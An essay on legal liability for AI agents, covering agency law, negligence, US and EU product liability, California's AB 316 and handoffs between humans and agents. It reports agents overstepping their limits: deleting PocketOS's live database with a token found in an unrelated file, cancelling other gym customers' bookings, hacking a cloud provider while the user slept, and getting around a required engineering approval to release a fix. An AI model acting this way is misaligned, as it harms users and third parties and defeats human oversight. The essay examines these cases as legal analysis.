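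In late April, a Cursor programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa recounts that the agent ran into a credential problem, found a token (a kind of password for programs) in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. This erased the live database and also the backups, which were stored too close to it to survive. It took about nine seconds, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards wrote a list of the ones it had broken.

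Deleting the database did not help PocketOS, but the agent was trying to remove an obstacle to its work, so this was also a means nobody chose. IMDA mentions a better example of an act unrelated to the task, in which an agent began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

Ferguson could answer that an agent has only the powers people give it. That is largely true of PocketOS, where, as Brinsa points out, the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. It is less true of the gym, where nobody gave Andrew's agent permission to cancel other people's bookings, and it could do so only because of a flaw in a third party's software.

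### When does an agent's act bind a person?

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to borrow from agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. An agent has actual authority if the person it acts for has given it permission, either expressly, as when a user switches on a purchasing option, or implicitly, as when a user has let the agent place similar orders for months without objecting. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe. If a shop puts an agent on its website to deal with customers, those customers can reasonably assume that the agent's offers are the shop's. A person can also ratify an unauthorised act afterwards by knowingly keeping the benefit.

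Andrew asked the agent to undo the stranger's removal, which is the opposite of ratifying it. But if he went to the classes knowing that the agent had booked them through the flaw, a court could treat him as having approved those bookings.

These rules fit software imperfectly because agency normally begins when both sides consent, and an AI agent cannot legally consent. IMDA's group discussed agency law briefly and then concentrated on contract and negligence.

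Companies have had little success in blaming the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline liable, because a company is responsible for the information on its website whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The case was fairly easy because the airline had put the chatbot on its own site to serve its customers. It is less helpful for deciding who is liable when a user, a software firm and a laboratory each controlled part of what happened.

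The company that supplies the AI can be a defendant too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims go ahead against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

A user also cannot authorise everything an agent does with the user's own account. Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, logged in to people's Amazon accounts at their request to browse and buy. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If the reasoning survives there, the user's permission will be a weak defence to a computer-hacking claim, and the company that supplies the agent may be the one defending the claim. Andrew's gym had a much stronger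 objection than Amazon, because his agent changed another customer's booking.

### Two computers in the middle of the night

Contracts raise another problem, because some contract rules depend on what a party knew. IMDA discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case about trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its system off from outside market prices. As a result, a trading program run by B2C2, a customer, sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate.

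Quoine tried to get out of the trades by relying on unilateral mistake, a rule that can release one party from a contract if the other knew about the mistake when they made the contract. Since no human at B2C2 had agreed to the individual trades, the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority considered the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood.

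The dissenting judge objected to letting "the unknown activities of two computers in the middle of the night" settle the matter. He would have asked whether every reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought it a gross error. On that test, Quoine should have won.

The majority's approach suits B2C2's program better than it suits an AI agent. The program was deterministic, meaning that it followed fixed rules and the same inputs produced the same trades, so its programmer could work out in advance what it would do. An AI agent can make choices that neither its programmer nor its user considered, so examining what they had in mind may reveal nothing about the transaction. IMDA also worries that the majority's approach would let the people who control an agent escape responsibility because it behaved unexpectedly. The dissent's approach avoids that problem, but businesses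 would be less sure that their contracts were binding, since a judge might later decide that a price was too good to be true.

For ordinary purchases by AI agents, the dissent seems the better starting point. A price 250 times the market rate is strong evidence of a mistake, no matter who wrote the software, and a seller who wants certainty can set its system to stop and query such orders.

### What California's AB 316 changes

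Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If Andrew's gym had been in California, neither he, the people behind OpenClaw nor Anthropic could have defended against a claim simply by blaming the agent.

Under the law, defendants can still make most of their other arguments, including that they took reasonable care, that their conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was more at fault. The person suing still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability.

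AB 316 takes the same excuse away from everyone in the chain, whether provider, deployer or user, but it does not determine who pays, because it gives none of them a new duty or a fixed share of the loss. Yao also notes this limit. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Colorado law that goes further within a narrow field. From January 2027, that law will divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when someone sues under the state's discrimination law over a decision materially influenced by covered automated technology.

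### Negligence, with a sleeping user

To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and caused a loss that was not too remote. IMDA's group applied these requirements to a hypothetical case.

Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. Her personal data, including her card details, is in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, which thieves use to steal some of those customers' identities. The agent's written reasoning shows that it classed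 the hack as high-impact and would have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

**Duty.** The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. They were less sure that the relationship was close enough for a duty. Company Y had never dealt with Z's customers, and a duty to protect them would come close to a duty to everyone in the world. The arguments for a duty are that companies intend their agents to be used at scale and that people already expect companies to fix security flaws after release. Some members also thought that a company with more control over how an agent works should have to consider more of the people it might harm.

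**Standard of care.** The group looked at what each party controlled and what it could reasonably have done:

| Party | Care that might be reasonable | The party's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclose remaining weaknesses | It knew nothing about Alice or Z |
| Company Y, the deployer | Test the agent for unsafe acts; build in human approval | It warned users that the agent might act unexpectedly |
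| Alice, the user | Tell the agent to ask first; monitor its work | She told it to ask, and she was asleep |
| Cloud provider Z | Secure its servers, perhaps against agents in particular | It met the industry's security standard |

The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", and such a person can hardly be expected to watch an agent all night. Andrew might face a stricter test, because he works for a company that sells AI and the standard can take a user's background into account. Even so, it is hard to name a precaution he should have taken. ASD advises using agents only for low-risk tasks, and booking a gym class seems to be one.

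Company Y is in a weaker position. It sold a general-purpose agent to the public, and an approval step that depends on the agent choosing to ask is not much of a safeguard. But a firmer approval step may fail too. One member of the group described a real agent that fixed a bug in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the fix before release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval and released the fix. A reasonable deployer would also limit what the agent can do without approval.

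The model's training, Company Y's design and Alice's instructions together caused the agent's conduct. The agent's written reasoning suggests that better instructions would not have helped, since it recognised the ones it had and set them aside. That evidence would clear Alice if a court could rely on it, but a model's account of its reasoning does not always accurately reflect how it reached a decision. Some members thought claimants would find it nearly impossible to pinpoint what had gone wrong, while others considered this a familiar difficulty that courts could manage.

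Courts may not need to examine a model's internals to find fault. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances. An agent that hacks a server to sign someone up for a class seems a similar case. The inference shows that something went wrong, but not whether the provider or the deployer was at fault, so being able to sue both would help Z's customers most.

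### Foreseeing a harm and foreseeing how it happens

In negligence, a court asks whether the defendant could have foreseen the risk of harm when deciding if there was a duty, and the type of harm when deciding which losses count. It does not usually ask whether anyone could have foreseen the exact way the harm happened. This weakens an argument defendants will often make, that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

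The rule is older than AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963 that IMDA cites, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when one fell in and exploded. Nobody expected an explosion, but burns are an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children can reach them, so the boy won.

IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have expected theft, but it should have expected that a trading agent could lose people money. The same reasoning applies to PocketOS, because lost data is a foreseeable result of letting a programming agent near a live system, even if nobody imagined that it would find a token in an unrelated file.

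Alice's case is harder. A missed booking or an unwanted charge is foreseeable when an assistant signs someone up for a class, but identity theft among a cloud provider's other customers is a different type of harm. Several members of the group thought the hack was arguably too abnormal an escalation for the losses to count as foreseeable.

Other members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so the unpredictability is foreseeable, and a company that lets an agent browse the web freely has chosen to take that risk. This argument has some force, but it can't be taken literally. If knowing that something unexpected might happen is enough, every party could have foreseen every loss, and courts would need another way to decide which losses are too remote.

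Particular kinds of misconduct become foreseeable as people report them. IMDA published Alice's story in May 2026, OpenAI then disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and in August a real agent exploited a flaw in a booking system to get its user into a class. A developer could perhaps have called such hacking unforeseeable in 2024, but anyone releasing a general-purpose agent in December 2026 would find that much harder to argue.

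A victim can still go uncompensated under negligence law. IMDA's group accepted that the hack in Alice's case might have happened even though every party took reasonable care. Strict liability would cover that loss, but Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that US courts were unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if judges saw AI as socially useful.

### Claims about a defective design

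In the US, an injured person can also argue that the agent was a defective product. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to say that an agent lacked guardrails, did not require human approval for high-stakes actions or was not tested enough. Courts will probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. Claimants may also argue that a vendor failed to warn customers of a risk, such as that the agent might enter other companies' systems without permission.

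The prominent US cases so far are mostly about chatbot conversations. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable, and other suits blame it for deaths and mental distress. These cases may establish whether AI software counts as a product, but a claim about an agent's actions could be simpler because a safer design may be easier to identify. It is difficult to specify a safer way for a chatbot to talk to a distressed person for months, but at PocketOS, a safer design would have required confirmation before anyone, human or AI, could delete a live database.

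That argument would work best against the cloud provider, whose platform accepted the deletion without requiring a second step. Cursor and Anthropic could reply that they controlled neither that platform nor where PocketOS left its tokens.

### Yao's test, applied to the gym

Yao tries to sort these cases by how the agent's conduct relates to the user's plan. If the user controls each step, the agent is a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the user sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. If the agent recommends something and a person carries it out, Yao compares that person to a professional who relies on a consultant's advice. If the agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own, Yao calls this "autonomous drift" and treats it like an employee's frolic.

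Courts would classify the particular step that did the harm by asking four questions about the agent's log. For the removal of the stranger from the gym's waitlist, the answers would probably be:

- Was there a human goal? Yes, Andrew wanted to move up the waitlist.
- Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act? Yes, removing someone ahead of him moved him up.
- Was the act within the agent's permissions? No, the software let it happen, but neither Andrew nor the gym had allowed it.
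- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Yes, it affected a third party, and the agent could not reverse it.

The removal was therefore an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, so the contractor comparison applies. People who hire a contractor to achieve a result are generally not liable for the methods the contractor chooses. Yao would place responsibility mainly on the developer or deployer that let the agent take such steps without asking, but would also hold the user partly responsible if they had knowingly given the agent blanket authority.

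This seems fair for Andrew, but the contractor comparison has the same weakness as the frolic rule, because excusing the user is safe only if a developer or deployer actually pays. Andrew, like MJ Rathbun's operator, may have been the only deployer. The test could also favor users who give vague instructions. A user who writes "get me into that class" controls less of the agent's method than one who writes careful instructions, and so looks more like a customer who left everything to a contractor. Yao partly deals with this by counting a knowing choice of autonomous mode against the user. Courts should go further and treat failing to set obvious limits as careless in itself, at least for businesses.

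Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would require developers to build in confirmation before high-risk actions, clear signs of uncertainty, regular checks against the user's goals, and reliable logs. An advantage is that a court can check whether a confirmation step exists without understanding how the model works. But Yao acknowledges that no one has tested the framework against real court decisions, and that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading them.

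### What happens when jurors blame the AI

In the US, juries often decide how to divide fault, and some jurors may want to give part of it to the agent. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 199 people recruited online. Each read two of four invented cases in which someone lost $100,000. In one, a restaurant owner asked an agent to fix his slow website but didn't mention that a neighbour's shop used the same server. The server was full, so the agent deleted old order data, most of which belonged to the shop, without asking.

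Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot bear legal fault.

Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. The share was higher where the AI company had contributed to the harm. In the deleted-data case, 37 per cent of answers gave the AI some fault, and one participant gave it 65 per cent of the fault because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first".

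In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), at least some of the fault passed to the victim or the user. It went to the victim alone in 23 answers, the user alone in 31, and both in 17. Someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI would expect the fault to pass to the company instead.

Part of this is arithmetic, because if people remove the AI and scale everyone else's share up in proportion, the victim and user automatically get more. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted only shifts beyond proportional scaling, and found them in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). Three participants in another case show how much the difference matters. Each began by putting 10 per cent of the fault on the victim, 40 on the company, 35 on the user and 15 on the AI. The last two columns assume that the victim's share reduces the award and each defendant pays only its own share.

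| Where the AI's 15 per cent went | Victim | Company | User | Victim collects if both pay | Victim collects if only the company can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| To everyone, in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| To the victim and user, along with some of the company's share | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

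In the final phase, participants learned how their percentages would affect payments. A third of them saw rules under which payments change gradually, as in the table. The others saw a rule with a threshold, such as one that gives the victim nothing if they were at least half to blame. Few answers crossed the threshold after participants learned about it (10 of 258, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not been told). One participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for the victim to be paid, and gave the same reasons as before.

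The study is stronger evidence that people blame AI than of how real juries would act on that blame. Participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and a record of completing online studies, and they decided alone, with no lawyers and no discussion. They also answered the same question twice, first with the AI on the verdict form and then without it. Real jurors do not normally do this, and some of the change between answers may reflect second thoughts.

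In the deleted-data case, when the AI was left out, participants put an average of 41 per cent of the fault on the victim, a shop owner who had ignored two emails about backups. A company like PocketOS, which lost its backups along with its database, could have its compensation reduced by a similar share.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting the victim collect the full award from any careless deployer or user, a rule known as joint and several liability. In the last row of the table, the victim could then collect $75,000 from the company even if the user had no money. The victim would still get $15,000 less than in the first row, because that share of the fault had moved to the victim.

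### The order for 2,000 chairs

At 10:00, an employee of the furniture importer told the agent to order 200 chairs, and it ordered 2,000. The importer, which is the user, loses $90,000, or $50 for each of the 1,800 unwanted chairs. No third party has lost anything, and the seller has made an unusually large sale.

Cancelling the order would cost the importer least, but the seller will probably hold it to the contract. Although the employee authorised only 200 chairs, the importer had connected the agent to its ordering account, and a seller that had filled earlier orders from that account could reasonably believe this one was genuine. If the importer noticed the mistake and then decided to sell the extra chairs at a profit, the seller could also argue that the importer had ratified the order.

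The importer could plead mistake, with *Quoine* as a guide. If the seller's system accepted the order automatically, the majority's approach would require the importer to show that the system's programmer knew of the mistake when writing the program, which is almost impossible. Under the dissent's approach, the test would be whether a reasonable furniture seller would have recognised an error. An order for ten times the usual quantity is suspicious, but much less so than a price 250 times the market rate, because shops sometimes open new branches. The importer would need a long record of small orders to have a good chance.

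IMDA describes a more reliable protection. A company whose staff review its agent's purchases weekly can negotiate a right to reverse them within that week. With that right, the importer could have reversed the order at the next review and ordered the 200 chairs it wanted.

Without one, the importer has to claim against the software firm or the laboratory, and its chances depend on how 200 became 2,000. If the employee typed an extra zero, the agent did what it was told, and the importer has little to complain about except perhaps the lack of a check on the number. If the instruction was clear, the best claim is against the software firm, which let the agent make a large financial commitment without confirmation. The firm can reply that the importer never set a spending limit. The laboratory can say that all models sometimes misread numbers and that firms building on them know this, which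 is a decent answer unless the laboratory hid an unusual weakness.

Suppose a court puts 60 per cent of the fault on the software firm and 40 per cent on the importer. The importer would recover $54,000 and bear the other $36,000. But the importer has lost only money, which makes a negligence claim harder, especially between businesses that could have agreed in their contract who bears such losses. If the software firm's terms resemble Company Y's, they make the importer responsible for everything the agent does.

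## Who answers after an agent has handed over its work?

Three weeks after the agent drafts the furniture importer's customs form, a penalty for the form arrives. One of the importer's clerks was the last person to handle the form, and the software firm will say that its responsibility ended when the clerk approved it.

That argument suits some handoffs better than others. Someone who accepts finished work, as the clerk did, has a chance to find the mistake, but someone who gets an unfinished job back may have a crisis to deal with and very little time. When an agent passes work to another agent, there may be no person involved.

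### When the owner accepts the work

Builders made the software firm's argument in the nineteenth century. Under a rule that American lawyers call "completed and accepted", a contractor's liability to outsiders ended when the owner accepted the building, even if careless work later injured someone. The Connecticut Appellate Court's *Minton v. Krish* (1994) traces the rule to *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case from 1842, and to the contract rule of privity. California adopted the rule in 1857. A later judgment, reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, quotes the reasoning that owners had to put the work through "proper tests" before accepting it, because other people's safety depended on it.

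Judges also justified the rule by the contractor's loss of control, which Kenison (1956), in *Russell v. Arthur Whitcomb, Inc*, described as the most common reason for it. An opinion on Georgia law, available from case.law, quotes the related argument that acceptance "deprives the contractor of all opportunity to rectify his wrong". For example, a builder who realises that a staircase is unsafe can't enter the owner's house and fix it without permission.

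The rule could be harsh on outsiders. The Zweig Letter's *Is There a Doctrine in the House?* describes a case about a falling cornice in which the court blamed only the owner, who had failed to inspect it and guard against its deterioration. The injured person had no say in the building work or the inspection.

Courts began to make exceptions for defects that the owner could not discover and for work that was "imminently dangerous", according to LDM Law's *Accepted Completed Work Doctrine Evolving* (2013). Many courts eventually adopted a foreseeability rule instead, which keeps contractors liable if they could reasonably have foreseen that their carelessness would injure other people. Courts had already largely abandoned the privity requirement for defective products, which made it harder to defend for buildings. Most jurisdictions still followed the old rule in the 1950s, but Troutman's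 *The Completed and Accepted Doctrine* counts only 21 states that allow some form of it, including California and New York.

In California, accepting the work moves liability to the owner only if a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect, according to *Neiman v. Leo A. Daly*, a 2012 decision quoted by ConstructionRisk.

Suppose a programmer at a clinic approves an agent's code and adds it to the live booking system. Anyone who reads the code should notice if it plainly deletes every appointment more than a month away, but a careful reader could easily miss a fault that appears only on the night the clocks change. In California, a patient injured by a missed appointment might be able to sue only the clinic if the fault was obvious, but could also sue the agent's supplier if it was hard to spot. Under the foreseeability rule, the patient could sue both in either case. That seems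 fairer, since the patient had no part in the approval. The reasonable-inspection test is more useful afterwards, for dividing the loss between the clinic and the supplier.

The argument about control is also weaker for software. A firm that discovers its agent has been using outdated tariff codes cannot correct forms that customers have already filed. But it can write to every customer who filed one, so its duty to warn them should not end when they accept the work.

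The customs form case differs from the building cases because the importer both accepted the work and suffered the loss. Even at its strictest, the old rule left contractors liable to the owner. The clerk's approval may reduce what the software firm owes the importer, but the firm can't use the old rule to avoid liability altogether.

### When is approval a real check?

IMDA's working group accepted that meaningful human approval becomes harder to sustain as agents work faster and on more complex tasks. It suggested requiring approval for significant decisions but only monitoring routine, low-risk ones. That would help, because people who have to approve everything have less time for the decisions that matter.

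How much checking is reasonable depends on its cost. If the clerk costs $30 an hour, a two-minute look at a form costs $1 and an hour's review costs $30. The extra $29 is worth spending if it prevents a $25,000 penalty at least once in about 860 forms. An importer that files a few dozen forms a year may not know whether its agent makes mistakes that often. The software firm can measure the error rate across all its customers. If it never told customers the rate, it should have a harder time blaming the clerk for a quick look.

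To check a form, the clerk needs the facts about the goods as well as enough time. In the US tariff, wooden-framed chairs have one code if they are upholstered and another if they are not. A clerk who sees only the code and the number of chairs can't tell whether the code is right. With the supplier's product description, the clerk might find a mistake in five minutes. Asking the agent whether its own form is correct adds little, since the agent may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

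The clerk also needs the power to reject a form. If rejecting one means the goods miss their ship and a manager complains, an approval is weak evidence that anyone judged the form correct.

### When the agent gives the job back

Automated driving offers a detailed model for handing an unfinished job back to a person. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car that is driving itself may issue a "transition demand", requiring the person in the driving seat to take control within a set period. Ministers must set requirements for these demands, as far as is reasonably practicable. Anyone who might legally be in that seat, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand. They must have enough time to get ready and take over, and the car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. If they have not taken over when the period ends, the car must alert them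 again and deal safely with the situation.

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), sets out when that person can be guilty of a driving offence. Until the period ends, they generally commit no offence because of how the car drives. After that, they lose this protection even if they never touched the wheel, unless the offence results from the car failing to cope safely with an unanswered demand, as required.

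Drivers who do take over also get some protection from problems the car has already caused. If the car is approaching a red light so fast that no careful driver could stop in time, a driver who takes the wheel is not guilty of an offence that results from what the car did earlier, unless their driving after the takeover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The Act's protection has exceptions, including for unpaid tolls and for people who deliberately tamper with the system to use it where they shouldn't. A driver who relies on the protection usually has to prove that the car was driving itself and that the transition period had not ended.

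Drivers can't yet rely on any of this, because the sections on transition demands and driver protection were not in force as of June 2026. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. Ministers cannot authorise a car under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. That statement was still a draft when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) appeared in September. Some other parts of the Act have started, including a permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services, which Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports came into force on 15 May.

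The law on compensating victims is further along. Since April 2021, *Automated vehicles*, the first part of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018), has made a car's insurer liable for injuries and most property damage when the car causes an accident while driving itself. Victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, but their own fault can reduce the payment. The insurer can then claim against anyone else who was liable, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains.

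If a car hits a cyclist just before the driver takes over, the insurer pays under the 2018 law. If it hits the cyclist just after, the cyclist may have to prove that the driver was careless, but the claim normally still goes to the car's insurer. Taking over changes who is to blame and what the victim must prove, whereas accepting a ride-hail match in the US changes how much insurance is available.

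These rules would have helped Alice, whose agent hacked a cloud provider because she was asleep and her class might fill up. If she had not answered a request, the agent would not have had permission to go ahead and would have had to choose a safe outcome, which here meant missing the class. Alice would not have become responsible by failing to answer at midnight, because she had no real chance to take over while asleep. A company with staff on duty all night could reasonably accept a much shorter deadline than she could.

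A car can often pull over safely, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a shop's records may leave some orders in the old system and some in the new one. The deployer has to prepare a safe stopping point in advance, for instance by keeping the old system running until a person confirms the move. If that is impossible, the agent probably shouldn't start the job while nobody is available.

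The protection for inherited problems would also be useful in an office. Suppose an agent gives a bookkeeper 300 half-processed invoices at 17:55, after paying some of them twice. She should not be responsible for those duplicate payments. But if she sees that the payment program is still running and goes home without stopping it, she or her employer should bear some responsibility for the duplicates that follow.

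### When one agent hands over to another

An agent can also give part of a job to a specialist agent. Srinivasan argues in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that liability rules still assume a single agent with an identifiable developer, deployer and user. But an agent from Company X may call one from Company Y, which calls one from Company Z, without any person choosing that combination. The deployer may not know which agents took part.

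She thinks several existing rules fit such cases badly. Product law covers manufacturers that assemble parts made by others, but it assumes that somebody selected the parts beforehand. An employer's liability for its workers depends on identifying who authorised the work. Courts can divide fault among several companies, but only with evidence of what each one contributed.

Srinivasan also objects that California's AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. This seems less of a problem, since the law removes that defence for everyone in the chain. But Company X can still argue that Company Z's agent caused the harm and that X neither built nor used that agent. Without a record of what passed between the agents, a victim may be unable to rebut this argument.

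As a remedy, she would require a log entry at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that connects it to its developer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also proposes an auditable chain with one entry per handoff.

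Logs help establish what happened, but legislators would still have to decide who pays. Srinivasan offers several options, including a presumption that the developer of the agent that coordinated the others is mainly responsible. The developer could rebut this presumption with evidence.

The ordinary law of agency supports that presumption. A human agent generally needs permission to appoint someone else to do the client's work. If a shipping agent has permission and appoints a customs broker, the shipping agent is responsible to its client for the broker's mistakes. The client deals with the shipping agent and may never have heard of the broker. If the shipping agent instead recommends a broker and the client hires the broker, the shipping agent is usually responsible only for a careless recommendation.

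Suppose the importer's bookkeeping agent passes the tariff question to a specialist agent it found online, and the specialist gets the tariff code wrong. The software firm that let its agent choose specialists resembles the shipping agent that appointed the broker. The firm should answer to the importer for the mistake and then try to recover the loss from the specialist's developer. If the importer chose and connected the specialist itself, the firm should bear much less responsibility.

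The comparison is limited because the shipping agent's responsibility for the broker is a duty to its client, which does not automatically help outsiders. The presumption could also ruin a small coordinating firm over a much larger company's mistake. Still, that firm can restrict its agent to specialists with known developers and adequate insurance, while a victim has no say in which agents are used.

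### The EU's rule on control after sale

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the product liability rules of 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product. A preamble passage reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* treats AI system providers as manufacturers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

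The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after" that date, and the old directive continued to apply only to products from before it, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The EU corrected the error in May.

Courts normally assess a product as it was when it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, courts assess the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply software updates is enough to count as control. An agent that runs on its manufacturer's servers may not leave the manufacturer's control while it is still on sale.

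A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software or an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the bookkeeping firm's October update makes its agent dangerous, the firm can't avoid liability by proving that the agent was safe in January. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the new rules' start date may also bring an older product under them.

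Human approval protects the manufacturer much less here than under the accepted-work rule. Suppose a defective hospital agent recommends ten times the right dose, a nurse approves it and the dose injures the patient. The nurse's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the patient's own fault could. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the payment from the hospital under national law, but it cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract.

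Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant material, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

Another presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage. A claimant who shows that either is likely can have the court presume it. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions with evidence.

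The directive could also help with chains of agents. It makes a manufacturer liable for a defective component that someone else connected to its product with the manufacturer's consent. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them. A firm that lets its agent call outside specialist agents has arguably consented to those connections. For the harms the directive covers, these rules come close to Srinivasan's presumption, though courts have yet to decide whether they extend to agents chosen during a task.

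Those harms are limited to death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and only human beings can claim for them. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes do not count. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) summarises it, a firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money lost.

None of the furniture importer's three incidents would qualify. The supplier's design files were business data, and the unwanted chairs and the customs penalty are financial losses. PocketOS could not claim for its database either. Even the people who had their identities stolen after Alice's agent exposed their files would struggle to claim, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data but not leaks. The directive also exempts free software developed outside a commercial activity, which could include OpenClaw.

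Many countries were slow to turn the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. On 1 December, Nicolas (2026) told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules would cover apps and AI from 9 December. Austria was further behind. Its parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). These delays matter to victims because they generally can't use a directive to sue a private party until a state has put it into national law.

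The EU had also proposed separate AI liability rules, but the European Commission withdrew them. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules.

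### The clerk with two minutes, an hour or a warning

Suppose the importer's shipment contains 200 wooden chairs, 60 of them upholstered, and the agent gives all 200 the code for chairs without upholstery. The customs authority fines the importer $25,000. Since the directive does not apply, the importer would have to rely on its contract with the software firm or on a negligence claim, and the lack of physical damage is again a problem for the negligence claim.

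If the clerk had only two minutes, who decided that two minutes was enough matters. A firm that advertised "approve in seconds" encouraged customers to give forms only a glance. If the firm instead told customers to compare each form with the invoice, and the importer gave its clerks no time to do so, the importer chose to take the risk.

An hour helps the firm's case only if the clerk could have found the error in that time. The word "upholstered" on an invoice beside the form would make the mistake fairly easy to spot. If the firm's approval screen left out the product descriptions and gave the clerk no way to open them, the extra 58 minutes would change very little.

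A useful warning would identify the problem, as in "I could not tell whether 60 of these chairs are upholstered." Approving the form without checking would then be careless. A general notice that AI makes mistakes should count for much less. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain might otherwise rely on such notices, leaving users with all the risk.

The shares below are guesses. They assume that a court allows the claim, that the contract does not settle the matter and that the laboratory was not at fault.

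| What happened when the clerk approved the form | Software firm pays | Importer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes, as the firm's advertising encouraged | $17,500 (70%) | $7,500 (30%) |
| Two minutes, against the firm's advice | $7,500 (30%) | $17,500 (70%) |
| An hour, with the invoice on screen | $5,000 (20%) | $20,000 (80%) |
| An hour, with no access to product descriptions | $20,000 (80%) | $5,000 (20%) |
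| A specific warning, which the clerk ignored | $2,500 (10%) | $22,500 (90%) |

The firm still pays something after a specific warning because it could have made the agent wait for an answer about the chairs before letting the clerk approve the form. In every case, the importer has to pay the customs authority the full $25,000 and then pursue the firm for its share. A share of $2,500 would hardly be worth a lawsuit.

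## Do contracts and insurance cover every phase?

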